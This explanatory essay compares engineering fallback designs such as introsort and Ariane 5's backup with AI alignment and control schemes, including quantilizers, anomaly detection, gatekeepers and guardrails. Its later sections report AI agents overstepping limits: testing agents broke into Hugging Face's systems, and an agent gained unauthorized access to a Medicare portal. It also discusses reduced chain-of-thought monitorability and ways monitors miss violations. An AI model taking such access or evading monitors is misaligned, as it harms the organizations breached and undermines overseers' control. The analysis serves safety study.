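A backup that exactly copies the main system can protect against a broken wire, but not against a design error. The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight, on 4 June 1996. According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the cause was in the rocket's two inertial reference systems, which measured its orientation and movement. One was active and the other ran alongside it, ready to take over, but their hardware and software were identical, so the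 backup had the same design error.

Ariane 5's active and standby guidance units were both still running a routine that aligned their sensors before launch. The engineers had kept it from the Ariane 4 software, although it served no purpose after lift-off. Ariane 5 followed a different trajectory from Ariane 4, and one value became too large to convert to an integer. The specification required the processor to shut down after any such error, so the standby unit stopped, the active one stopped almost immediately afterwards, and the rocket had no valid guidance data.

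The Board traced this to a habit of planning only for random hardware faults. If a processor breaks at random, shutting it down and switching to the other makes sense. But here both processors were healthy, and the conditional probability in the formula above was practically 1.

The Board concluded that a ground test with simulated flight data would have exposed the fault. But the units' specification didn't include Ariane 5's trajectory, and the full flight simulations used software models instead of the real units.

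### Retries that keep an overload going

A fallback can also prolong the failure it responds to. In *Metastable failures in distributed systems*, Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021) introduced the term "metastable failure" for a failure that persists after its trigger is gone. The usual example is retries, which computers send when a server hasn't answered in time.

*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) simulates a server that can process 35 requests per time step and normally receives 30. A client repeats any request that has gone unanswered for four steps. After a small surge, the server uses its spare capacity to catch up. A larger surge leaves a queue so long that new requests also wait more than four steps. If each is repeated just once, the server receives 60 requests per step, and the queue keeps growing after the surge ends. The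 server also wastes time on repeats of requests it has already answered.

Huang and colleagues searched public incident reports and identified 22 probable cases at 11 organizations. At least 4 of 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services over a decade were of this type. Retries sustained the failure in more than half of the cases, and the longest outage lasted over three days. The reports often lacked detail, so the classification involved some judgment. In most cases engineers had to reduce the load to restore service, for example by rejecting requests.

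Farahbakhsh and colleagues argue that the fault comes from how the components interact. Retrying recovers lost messages, and the server on its own will clear any temporary queue. But when the server is slow, the client retries, which slows the server further and triggers more retries. Proving each component correct separately would not reveal this loop. The general bound B + S + F assumes that the failed attempt doesn't slow the fallback, and here it does.

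Waiting longer before each new retry stops the overload but delays some answers. Farahbakhsh and colleagues prefer to put retries in a separate queue and serve original requests first, which avoids the extra delay.

### Fast protocols under attack

An attacker can cause the conditions that a design treats as rare. Byzantine fault-tolerant systems keep copies of a service on several servers and give correct answers even if a few servers behave arbitrarily or maliciously. Designers made these systems very fast when every machine works properly, with slower procedures for handling faults.

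*Making Byzantine Fault Tolerant Systems Tolerate Byzantine Faults* (Clement, Wong and colleagues, 2009) tested four such protocols with the faults they were supposed to tolerate. Clement and colleagues' slides give the results in operations per second. The "primary" is the server that currently leads the others.

| Protocol | No faults | Faulty client | Flood from clients | Faulty primary | Other faulty server |
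|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PBFT | 62,000 | 0 | crash | 1,000 | 250 |
| Q/U | 24,000 | 0 | crash | n/a | 19,000 |
| HQ | 15,000 | n/a | 4,500 | n/a | crash |
| Zyzzyva | 65,000 | 0 | crash | crash | 0 |

Zyzzyva, the fastest protocol when there were no faults, stopped working in all four tests. Aardvark, a new protocol proposed in the same paper, handled between 11,706 and 38,667 requests a second under a broad range of faults. Its peak speed was up to 40% below that of the fastest existing protocol, which is a considerable drawback for a system that is never attacked but a small one otherwise.

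*Prime* (Amir, Coan and colleagues, 2009) points out that a protocol can meet the standard definition of correctness and still be slowed by an attacker until it is nearly useless. The definition requires the system to make progress eventually but sets no minimum speed. A switch rule based on a timeout has a similar gap. If the other servers replace a primary that takes more than 2 seconds to respond, a malicious primary can answer every request in 1.9 seconds and stay in charge.

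### Remedies and what they cost

Gabrielson would rather make the main method more reliable than add a fallback. This is often good advice for a web service, but it doesn't help with quicksort or a neural controller, which have a fallback because the main method lacks a guarantee.

If a fallback is essential, Amazon exercises it as often as possible. A service can run both methods all the time and choose between their answers at random, though Gabrielson would then call the arrangement failover. A fallback that takes ten times as long as the main method and handles 1% of requests raises the average time by 9%. Regular use shows that the code still works, but not that the fallback can take over all the traffic. Amazon's database could have answered 1% of the shipping queries every day and still have locked up when it received all of them.

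A stricter approach is to do the same work whether or not anything has failed. *Modes Considered Harmful* describes a service that sends messages to another service and saves them to disk only when the other service is down. The essay recommends saving every message before sending it. Amazon similarly sends login credentials to its servers ahead of time. The credentials remain valid for many hours, so an interruption in delivery doesn't cause a rush of requests. The drawback is that the system always uses the resources the worst case requires, which engineers usually choose a hybrid design to avoid. For example, Amazon's site wouldn't have needed its caches if the database had been large enough to answer every query.

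Diversity reduces the number of shared faults. Shape of Code notes that writing N versions of a program used to cost about N times as much as writing one. Language models have made it far cheaper. The two experiments suggest that separate authors alone don't provide enough diversity. Knight and Leveson recommend copying hardware designers, who look for common causes of failure and change the design to remove them. They also describe systems that combine diversity with a safe default, such as a Swedish railway system that used two separately written signaling programs and turned the lights red if their outputs differed. Such a system can miss a fault that makes both programs give the same wrong answer, but any other fault only stops trains.

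Stopping at once takes little work to implement and is easy to test. Most programs exit when they run out of memory, and Gabrielson thinks this is usually reasonable. Amazon's web servers had the milder option of showing the page without a shipping estimate. On Ariane 5, stopping was disastrous, because a rocket in flight needs its guidance system. After the accident, ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* included a rule that no sensor should stop sending its best available data.

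### Why introsort escapes most of these objections

When introsort switches to heapsort, it sorts the same list in the same process without extra memory, so it can't overload a shared database or fail because memory has run out. It never returns part of the list to quicksort after the switch, which prevents the kind of loop that sustains a retry storm.

Heapsort's bound on running time also holds for the lists that make quicksort slow. If quicksort is too slow, the probability that the heapsort fallback is also too slow is therefore zero. Engineers don't have to estimate this probability from tests or assume that the two methods fail independently.

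Testing the switch is easy because a killer sequence triggers it on demand. An attacker can send many such sequences at once, but Musser counted only about five times as many operations for each as for a random list of the same length, so a server can plan for the extra load.

Introsort still has two of the weaknesses described above. An invalid comparison function can make both of its methods fail, and the code that starts the fallback can be wrong, as it was in Apache's library.

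## Alignment schemes built on typical-case success and bounded damage

Alignment researchers want AI systems to behave as intended even in situations that never came up in training. Developers have neither test results nor a proof for those situations.

Introsort can rely on heapsort because heapsort's guarantee covers the lists that make quicksort slow. Nobody has a component with a comparable guarantee for general-purpose AI, so alignment researchers have looked for other ways to limit the damage an AI can do. Some schemes restrict how far the AI can depart from behavior that people already trust, and others check each action against a model of the world. The simplest scheme assumes that no single decision can do much harm.

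### The low-stakes setting

In 2021, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano suggested first solving the easier case of low-stakes situations, in which people care very little about any small number of the AI's decisions. Only the AI's average behavior matters, over a period much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain it.

The scheme relies on training to produce good behavior on inputs similar to those the system has already encountered. When the inputs change, the AI may behave badly for a while, but developers train it on the new cases and its behavior improves. Since each decision matters little, the mistakes made in the meantime do little damage. Developers therefore don't have to foresee every difficult situation.

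Christiano also gives a formal version. Suppose the AI makes T decisions, and let Uₜ(y) be the expected utility if it outputs y at step t and behaves as intended from then on. Two more quantities describe the stakes:

- ρ is the largest difference that a single output can make to Uₜ;
- k is the delay before retraining takes effect, so the AI has learned from everything up to step t when it makes decision t + k.

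The goal is for total utility to fall short of an aligned model's by at most a constant times ρk√T, where T is the number of decisions. Because this limit grows with the square root of T, the average loss it allows per decision shrinks over time. Suppose an ordinary decision is worth about 1 unit, ρ is 1, k is 10 and the constant is 1. The shortfall is then at most 1,000 units over 10,000 decisions, or 10%, and 10,000 units over a million decisions, or 1%. If a single decision could lose a million units, the limit over a million decisions would be 10 billion units, far more than a million ordinary decisions are worth.

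To derive the bound, Christiano compares the AI's output yₜ with the output yₜ* of an aligned model. The loss at step t is Uₜ(yₜ*) − Uₜ(yₜ). The second term equals Uₜ₊₁(yₜ₊₁*), because in both cases the AI acts on its own up to step t and as intended afterwards. The intermediate terms therefore cancel when the losses are summed over all steps, leaving exactly the total shortfall.

Stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, keeps such a sum proportional to √T if the loss function is convex (roughly, bowl-shaped). The loss function of a neural network isn't convex, so this part of the argument isn't a proof. Christiano replies that any difficulty in finding the best network would hold back aligned and unaligned models alike. In any case, an alignment scheme has to show that an aligned model is not much harder to find than an unaligned one.

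The argument also assumes that developers can score decisions correctly. Some decisions can't be judged until years later, and people may not understand others at all. Christiano therefore thinks that even a low-stakes world could be very risky. Even if safeguards forced every large change to happen in thousands of small steps, the situation could get steadily worse because nobody understood each step.

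Other researchers questioned this way of dividing the problem. One suggested assuming instead that the AI is trying to optimize the true reward. Christiano objected that this assumption is unclear when reasonable ways of extending the reward to new situations disagree. The other researcher came to prefer the low-stakes assumption because it restricts the environment, which is given, rather than the AI system, which the scheme is supposed to produce.

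The same researcher noted that the setting also assumes away tampering, since an AI that seized control of its training could not be corrected. Christiano agreed, but argued that some real problems have low stakes. If a training method itself creates high stakes, the low-stakes assumption doesn't excuse the method. He conceded that the definition isn't fully rigorous, because Uₜ depends on the training procedure.

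Another commenter pointed out that generalizing remains difficult. The AI never has to generalize far, but whoever supplies the training signal has to judge the unfamiliar cases correctly. This seems to be the most serious objection, because retraining on wrong judgments would make the AI's behavior worse.

### When one decision can be catastrophic

Christiano sees the other half of alignment as handling catastrophes, where developers can't wait for a mistake and then retrain. He has proposed two main approaches.

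The first is adversarial training, in which people or programs search for inputs that make the model behave catastrophically, and the model is then trained on them. Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI laboratory, tested this in 2022 on a harmless stand-in for catastrophe. It trained a classifier to reject story continuations in which someone gets hurt, and paid contractors to find injuries the classifier missed. After adversarial training, the average time to find one rose from 13 to 26 minutes with a tool that suggested changes to the text, and from 20 to 44 minutes without it.

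The contractors took longer to find failures, but they still found them. Adversarial training doesn't bound the failures that nobody finds. It is weakest against a model that behaves badly only in response to something its testers can't fake, such as a real news event that hasn't happened yet.

The second approach, mechanistic anomaly detection, works without anyone finding the dangerous input in advance. Suppose an AI guards a diamond and reports that the diamond is safe because a camera shows it in its case. If a thief tapes a photograph over the lens, the AI makes the same report for a different reason. To detect such a change, researchers would first explain how the model's internal processes produce its outputs on a trusted set of inputs. If that explanation didn't account for a new output, a monitor would raise an alarm before anyone acted on the output.

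The early results come from artificial cases. Researchers at EleutherAI, a nonprofit laboratory, trained language models to answer questions wrongly whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the text. A detector that measured how unusual the model's internal activity was rated a random "Bob" case as more unusual than a random normal one about 95% of the time. In the group's later tests, results varied considerably between tasks and models.

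These detectors look for statistical oddity, which is a weaker test than checking an explanation. A model may do something unusual for harmless reasons, and when real failures are rare, false alarms can far outnumber them. If one output in a million is dangerous, a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of normal outputs raises about 10,000 false alarms for each dangerous output. The approach also needs a safe response to each alarm, such as asking a person, and Christiano's proposal includes no proof that one will always exist.

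### Quantilizers

Another way to limit the damage is to make the AI optimize less. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduces the quantilizer, a design by MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor. The announcement's example of the problem is an AI that is told to make money on the stock market and picks the most profitable plan it can find, even if that plan crashes the market.

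A quantilizer starts with a base distribution, which might describe how competent human traders behave. It ranks the possible actions by expected utility and samples at random from the top fraction q. With q = 0.01, it picks from the 1% of actions that look most profitable among those a human trader might take.

The safety guarantee takes one step to prove. The top fraction has a total probability of q under the base distribution, so when the quantilizer samples only from it, no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. For any cost that is never negative, therefore,

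expected cost ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under the base distribution.

The bound on a quantilizer's expected harm holds even if nobody has specified the harm or knows what it is. Suppose human traders cause a catastrophe once in a million actions. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer's risk is at most 10⁻⁶/0.01 = 10⁻⁴ per action. The risk reaches this limit if every catastrophic action ranks in the top 1%, which is plausible when crashing the market is profitable.

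If an AI system acts very often, a limit of 1 in 10,000 on the chance of catastrophe per action still allows a high total risk. Over 10,000 independent actions, each at the limit, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁴)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

| q | Highest risk per action | Highest risk over 10,000 actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitate the base distribution) | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% |
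| 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | 63% |
| 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 | over 99.99% |

Choosing one plan for all 10,000 actions doesn't help. A human following such a plan would have about a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and dividing that by 0.01 gives a limit of nearly 100%.

Taylor also proved that a quantilizer gets the most utility under a guarantee that holds for every possible cost. Such a guarantee requires capping each action's probability at 1/q times its base probability. A quantilizer gives each action the most probability the cap allows, starting with the best, until the total reaches 1.

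It is unclear whether that is enough to be useful. One critic observed that a quantilizer does about as well as a perfect optimizer whose plan must fit in log₂(1/q) bits, which is under 7 bits for q = 0.01. It would therefore rarely find a plan much better than the ones people already use. A smaller q lets it find better plans but weakens the guarantee in proportion.

The base rate matters as much as q, but it is as hard to establish by testing as the rate at which a main method and its fallback fail together. In practice, the base distribution would probably be a model trained to imitate people. If that model made a catastrophic mistake once in 10,000 actions, the limit for q = 0.01 would rise to 1% per action.

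### An agent that defers to a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that can ask a mentor to act in its place. The mentor may be a person or a program already known to be safe. The agent considers many world-models, which are hypotheses about how the world responds to actions, and updates their probabilities as it observes more.

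To choose an action, the agent collects world-models, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a fraction β of the total. It then follows the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward across these models. A higher β includes more models, which makes the agent more pessimistic.

A pessimistic agent would rarely try anything new on its own, so Cohen and Hutter add the mentor. At each step, the agent randomly draws one world-model and one hypothesis about the mentor, according to their current probabilities. It calculates how much reward the mentor would earn if both were true. If this exceeds the agent's own pessimistic estimate by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also takes over whenever the agent's best plan has a pessimistic value of zero.

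Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of asking for help tends to zero. Their main safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened before, such as a particular kind of catastrophe. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c·w).

Here w is the initial probability of the true world-model. For each event E, c compares w with the initial probability of a "doomed" copy of the true model, which is identical until E happens and gives zero reward from then on.

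The theorem works because of the doomed copy. Until E happens, the two models make identical predictions, so no observation can favor one over the other. If β is high enough, the doomed copy remains among the models the agent considers. Any plan that would cause E immediately then has a pessimistic value of zero, so the agent either prefers another plan or hands over to the mentor. The designers don't have to describe E or be able to recognize it.

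Limiting the risk this way requires extreme caution. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, β must be 0.9999999 to limit the risk to 1%. Letting the mentor act alone for a while first would help, because the agent would then start with more confidence in the true model. If this raised w to 0.5, β = 0.999995 would be enough.

The theorem applies equally to harmless novelties, so an agent this pessimistic would avoid many useful things that nobody had done before. It stops applying to an event once it has happened, because the doomed copy has then proved wrong. It also doesn't cover harm the mentor causes, which matters most early on, when the agent often asks for help.

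Even a very pessimistic agent can behave differently from its mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, although heads earns twice the reward. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time at any level of pessimism. A pessimistic agent will probably avoid actions the mentor would never take, but it may take the mentor's rare actions far more often than the mentor does. A quantilizer limits that increase to a factor of 1/q.

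Nobody could run this agent in a realistic world, because tracking so many world-models takes far too much computation. The performance results are also only asymptotic, so they give no limit on how long the agent takes to match its mentor. Cohen and Hutter explain that firm limits on total losses are impossible in general environments, because some mistakes can't be undone.

### Gatekeepers and guaranteed safe AI

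Runtime assurance depends on engineers having a good model of the aircraft or car. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose extending the approach to AI systems in general. Their designs have three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world;
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable;
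- a verifier, which proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't.

In the version closest to Simplex, the AI proposes an output, which takes effect only after the verifier approves it. The AI can remain a black box. Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend monitoring the system for signs that the world model is wrong. Switching off a self-driving car's controller in traffic would be dangerous, so the system needs a trustworthy backup that can bring it to a safe state. The backup has a simpler specification and relies on weaker assumptions about its surroundings.

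They also suggest approving an AI for only a limited period. If the verifier can't approve it again when the period ends, the AI shuts down or moves to a safe mode. The verifier then doesn't have to predict as far ahead each time.

The proposal allows world models ranging from a trained simulator that nobody can inspect to a set of equations proved consistent with physics. A modest model is enough to check that software rejects every login without the correct password, but to verify that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, engineers would need a definition of harm and a detailed account of what people do with advice.

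### Could a world model be good enough?

Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the objection that the world may be too complex, even in principle, to model accurately enough.

The first is that a model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee by the right amount. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps. A plan proved safe in the model is then safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This guarantee may be weak. If ε is one in a million and the plan has a million steps, the guaranteed probability is only about 37%. Someone also has to establish ε, which may be as hard as building the model.

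Their second reply is that the most worrying scenarios involve an AI that can reliably carry out complicated plans. If the world is predictable enough for that, they argue, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But the AI's model may be unreadable to people, and a gatekeeper needs one that people can check. Certifying an action is also harder than carrying out a plan, because the gatekeeper has to rule out every harmful result of each action it approves, while the AI only has to predict the results of one plan.

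Human behavior is the hardest case to model, and Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that any model of it could be both readable and highly accurate. They suggest listing a set of things people might do and requiring the AI's action to be safe for all of them. This avoids having to predict anyone exactly, but fewer actions pass as the list grows.

The last reply is that every approach to AI safety depends on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is true, but the approaches don't all depend on the same beliefs. In the low-stakes setting, developers only have to be able to correct mistakes, while a gatekeeper has to foresee them. Foresight is necessary when one action could be catastrophic, so the strength of the objection depends on the task. The objection is weak for software, where engineers can describe the relevant part of the world exactly, and strong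 for an assistant that advises millions of people.

### ARIA's change of plan

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, set out to build such a system. When it announced the program, the agency described a "gatekeeper" AI that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits on tasks such as balancing an electricity grid (ARIA, 2024).

The program no longer aims to build a consensus that powerful AI should be used only through gatekeepers, which was part of its original goal. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann writes that she now considers timely international agreement on this less likely. AI systems had also improved faster than the program expected, so it moved £18 million intended for training specialized models into general tools for mathematical modeling and proof.

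The main application of ARIA's Safeguarded AI program is now cybersecurity, according to its web page, *Safeguarded AI*. The agency canceled a planned second round of funding for uses such as power grids and supply chains, but the first-round projects will finish. It is spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. Ammann has replaced Dalrymple as director, and the £59 million program is due to end in late 2027.

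The largest public attempt to build a gatekeeper has shifted to the area where world models are easiest to write. The agency attributes this shift to the pace of AI progress and to politics, so it doesn't show that a gatekeeper is technically impossible. But nobody has yet demonstrated one for a general-purpose AI.

### Estimating the probability of harm

A gatekeeper might be able to use many uncertain world models instead of one that engineers have verified. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares these models to a committee of experts whose theories all fit the evidence. One expert is right, but nobody knows which. Averaging their forecasts could hide a danger that only the right expert sees. Acting on the most alarming forecast is safe, but the committee may forbid everything if even its least credible member counts.

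The method therefore uses only reasonably credible theories. It ranks theories from most to least probable given the data and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all theories ranked above it. The estimated risk of an action is the highest probability of harm under any remaining theory. The guardrail rejects the action if this estimate exceeds a threshold.

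Let p be the true theory's probability before any data came in. Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δp, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is never below the true risk of any action. For example, if p is 1% and δ is 5%, α has to be below 0.0005. Their proof, like Cohen and Hutter's, uses the fact that the true theory's probability is unlikely ever to fall far below its starting value.

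The guardrail was tested on a simple game in which an agent repeatedly chooses one of ten actions, for up to 25 rounds. A reward above a certain level makes the game explode, so the agent's goal conflicts with safety. There are 1,024 possible descriptions of the rewards, all equally likely at first. For the theorem to apply with δ at 5%, α would have to be below about 0.00005.

Over 10,000 games, a guardrail with a very low α rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and the agent died often. At intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail that averaged all the theories, sometimes with lower rewards and more deaths. When α was large, the guardrail usually underestimated the danger of actions with a 50% chance of causing an explosion. Most values of α that let the agent earn a lot were therefore too high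 for the theorem to guarantee anything useful.

Even a guardrail that knew the true theory let the agent die often when the threshold was 10%. If every action carries a 10% risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 rounds is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%. The threshold has to account for how many actions the agent will take, as with a quantilizer.

Unlike most monitors, the method can block an agent's first attempt to disable the system that records harm. A theory about actual harm and a theory about recorded harm make the same predictions until such tampering occurs, so a sufficiently cautious guardrail keeps both. It can then reject the attempt if the theory about actual harm counts tampering as harmful.

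The objection about world models still applies, because the proof assumes that the true theory is one of the candidates. If none is true, the candidates that best predict the data will generally be rated most probable, and they may still be badly wrong about rare disasters, which hardly appear in the data. Bengio and colleagues list this among the open problems, along with the amount of computation needed, the risk of excessive caution, and errors in the neural networks that would have to approximate the calculation. An agent might also learn to find actions whose risk the networks underestimate.

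### Refusals and weaker models in deployed assistants

AI companies already use simpler guardrails, mainly against users who ask for dangerous help. Anthropic runs separate classifiers to detect requests related to weapons such as dangerous pathogens. In a version it described in January 2026, a low-compute check of the model's internal activity screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. If that classifier also flags the exchange, the assistant refuses. Refusal is a safe default, as with solver timeouts, because a wrong refusal usually does the user little harm.

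Anthropic reported that this version refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. That is an upper limit on the false-alarm rate, because some of the refusals were presumably correct. The share of dangerous requests that get through is much harder to measure, since nobody knows how many such requests there are. Anthropic relied on more than 1,700 hours of attacks by testers, which can reveal weaknesses but can't establish a worst-case error rate.

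Some systems switch to another model instead of refusing. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it let users continue with the older Sonnet 4 when its classifiers interrupted a conversation. With GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model released in February 2026, OpenAI began rerouting requests to the less capable GPT-5.2 when they looked like high-risk hacking.

This is a hybrid design, but the fallback has no proof of good behavior. The fallback is a weaker model that is safer only because it has less knowledge of the dangerous subject, so the possible damage depends on how much help it can give. The design also gives no protection when the classifier misses a dangerous request, because the stronger model then answers it as usual.

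## Whether the engineering template carries over to alignment

An AI company that reroutes suspicious requests to an older model has a main method, a monitor, a switch rule and a fallback, just as introsort does. But introsort's guarantee comes from the way its parts work together, and a system can have all four parts without the guarantee. Five conditions matter most:

- a cheap monitor detects the failure;
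- little harm happens before the switch;
- a trusted fallback exists and takes over when it should;
- the monitor and the fallback don't fail along with the main method;
- the main method can't influence the switch.

Introsort meets all five conditions. The debate over whether AI systems can meet them was largely theoretical until 2026, when failures at AI companies tested some of the conditions in practice.

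### Detecting the failure

Introsort's depth counter takes almost no computation and directly limits the running time. Nobody has a comparable measure of misalignment, the tendency of an AI system to pursue something its developers didn't intend. Researchers disagree about how to define it, and the same action can be harmless or alarming depending on the reason for it. For example, a program that deletes a log file may be freeing disk space or hiding what it did.

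Developers therefore look for signs of misalignment. One of the most useful places to look has been the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers or acts. A second model can read this text and flag plans that look deceptive or unauthorized. But in September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that the reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's documentation, which calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

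OpenAI cautions that the findings come largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade its monitors, and says that Astra was better aligned overall. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as Sol.

The number of flags depends on the monitor as well as the model. Suppose two models each commit 100 violations, and the monitor catches 80 of the first model's but only 40 of the second's. The second model gets half as many flags for the same number of violations. Astra may well be better behaved, but to find that out from flags alone, OpenAI would have to know what share of violations its monitor misses for each model.

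A monitor that reads a model's reasoning relies on text the model produces, so improving the main method can make the monitor worse. Sorting doesn't have this problem, because a faster quicksort doesn't make the depth counter less accurate.

The best reply is that a monitor can work without measuring misalignment. A Simplex monitor only checks whether the backup could still recover the system, and AI developers can monitor for specific events, such as a connection to a forbidden network or the use of a password that the task didn't supply. These checks take few resources and don't require a theory of the model's goals.

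Designs with worst-case fallbacks work for dangers that engineers can list in advance. They help much less when each harmful action looks like ordinary work, for example when a model gives slightly bad advice or quietly weakens a piece of research. If no available monitor can distinguish sabotage from honest mistakes, Wan and colleagues' inequality applies, and no switch rule can catch most sabotage without also stopping most honest work.

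### Harm done before the switch

Introsort loses only time before its counter reaches zero. In Christiano's low-stakes setting, an AI system's mistakes similarly do little harm before developers retrain it. Outside that setting, the harm depends on how long a failure lasts and how much damage it does per day. Two incidents in 2026 give real figures for how long a failure can last.

Between July 11 and 13, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were supposed to have no internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on July 16, an alert flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's own network on July 19, and OpenAI connected the two on July 20, nine days after the intrusion began. OpenAI adds in its technical report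 that it had contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but as a customer checking whether the break-in had affected its own data.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several earlier signs that OpenAI missed or didn't act on. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using forbidden internet access and exchanging messages with other agents. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI's on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. After a more serious compromise in early July, the company took the affected service offline and made repairs. It resumed cybersecurity evaluations on July 7, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

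In June, then, the monitor worked but the switch rule failed. Detecting a problem sooner helps little if the people who receive the alert decide to carry on. Introsort avoids this by switching automatically.

The second incident took longer to come to light. On June 18, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending gained unauthorized access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), citing documents released by the Australian parliament, reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, after a review covering billions of agent runs. The company emailed the responsible agency on September 10, about 12 weeks after the access. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, OpenAI said it had spent the time since August "validating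 and investigating the facts".

Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's own systems had not detected the access either, and that its investigation would also look into why.

The damage seems to have been small. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names, OpenAI found no sign that it had reached patient records, and Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor". The long delay did little harm because the agent was doing little harm each day. But the delay didn't depend on what the portal contained, so it might have been just as long if the agent had found something valuable.

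These incidents don't prove that AI failures must go unnoticed for weeks. OpenAI hadn't been running its chain-of-thought monitors on the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got in. That estimate may be somewhat optimistic, since OpenAI used its investigation to make the monitors better at detecting this kind of behavior, and the next failure may look different.

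OpenAI has also tightened its switch rule. After the most severe alerts, responders now have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This makes stopping the safe default, as with Linux's eBPF verifier. Thirty minutes is much shorter than nine days, but the limit applies only after a monitor raises an alert. The Medicare access ended long before anyone at OpenAI knew about it.

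### A fallback that takes over when it should

Introsort can always fall back on heapsort. For an AI system, the usual candidate fallbacks are shutting it down, switching to a weaker model and pausing development.

Shutdown comes closest to a guarantee, because a model that isn't running can't act. But it requires developers to know where every copy is. OpenAI began containing the July incident within hours of the first alert, and by July 23 its staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of models responsible. On July 29 they found and shut down one more version that was still in light use. Finding copies that an AI system had hidden, or that someone had stolen, would be much harder than this cooperative search inside one company.

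Shutdown also leaves the task undone. That doesn't matter for a test, but it could for an AI system that runs a power grid. Such a system would need something like an aircraft's backup controller. A weaker model can take over some of the work, though without a proof that it will behave well.

Pausing development is a fallback that applies to a whole company rather than a single system. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes OpenAI's first pause, which followed the July incident and covered only some kinds of training. The largest planned runs stayed on hold for longer. In September, a research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. It restarted on October 1, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over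 security concerns*. Anthropic also had incidents and paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026).

These pauses show that AI companies will sometimes use the fallback even when it is expensive. In August, OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research", partly from the engineering work needed to meet its new security standards. Introsort can switch a million times a day because switching takes almost no time, but a company that loses weeks of training each time it switches has a strong incentive to decide that an alarm is false.

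Anthropic had tried to settle the matter in advance by pledging to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It removed that pledge in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The switch rule now depends on other companies' progress as well as the model's danger, whereas introsort switches to heapsort based only on its own recursion depth.

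The usual argument against one company pausing is that it does little good if a less careful competitor continues. This is a reasonable point about the world's total risk, but it also means that such a pause isn't a fallback with a known guarantee, because it doesn't limit what other companies' models do.

The companies' actions in 2026 don't fit either the hopeful or the cynical reading very well. OpenAI paused twice within about two months, and Anthropic paused even though it had dropped its pledge. Anthropic went further in November, when it suspended the general release of new advanced models, moved the early training of its next one from November to January, and introduced a 14-day wait before newly trained models may help research future ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei,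 described the six-week training delay as a precaution and not a response to a particular danger.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay that announced these steps, still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei wants development to slow down, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. The 2026 pauses lasted weeks, and the companies that imposed them also decided when to end them. These pauses are therefore poor evidence about whether a company would hold back for a year while its competitors didn't.

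### Failing together

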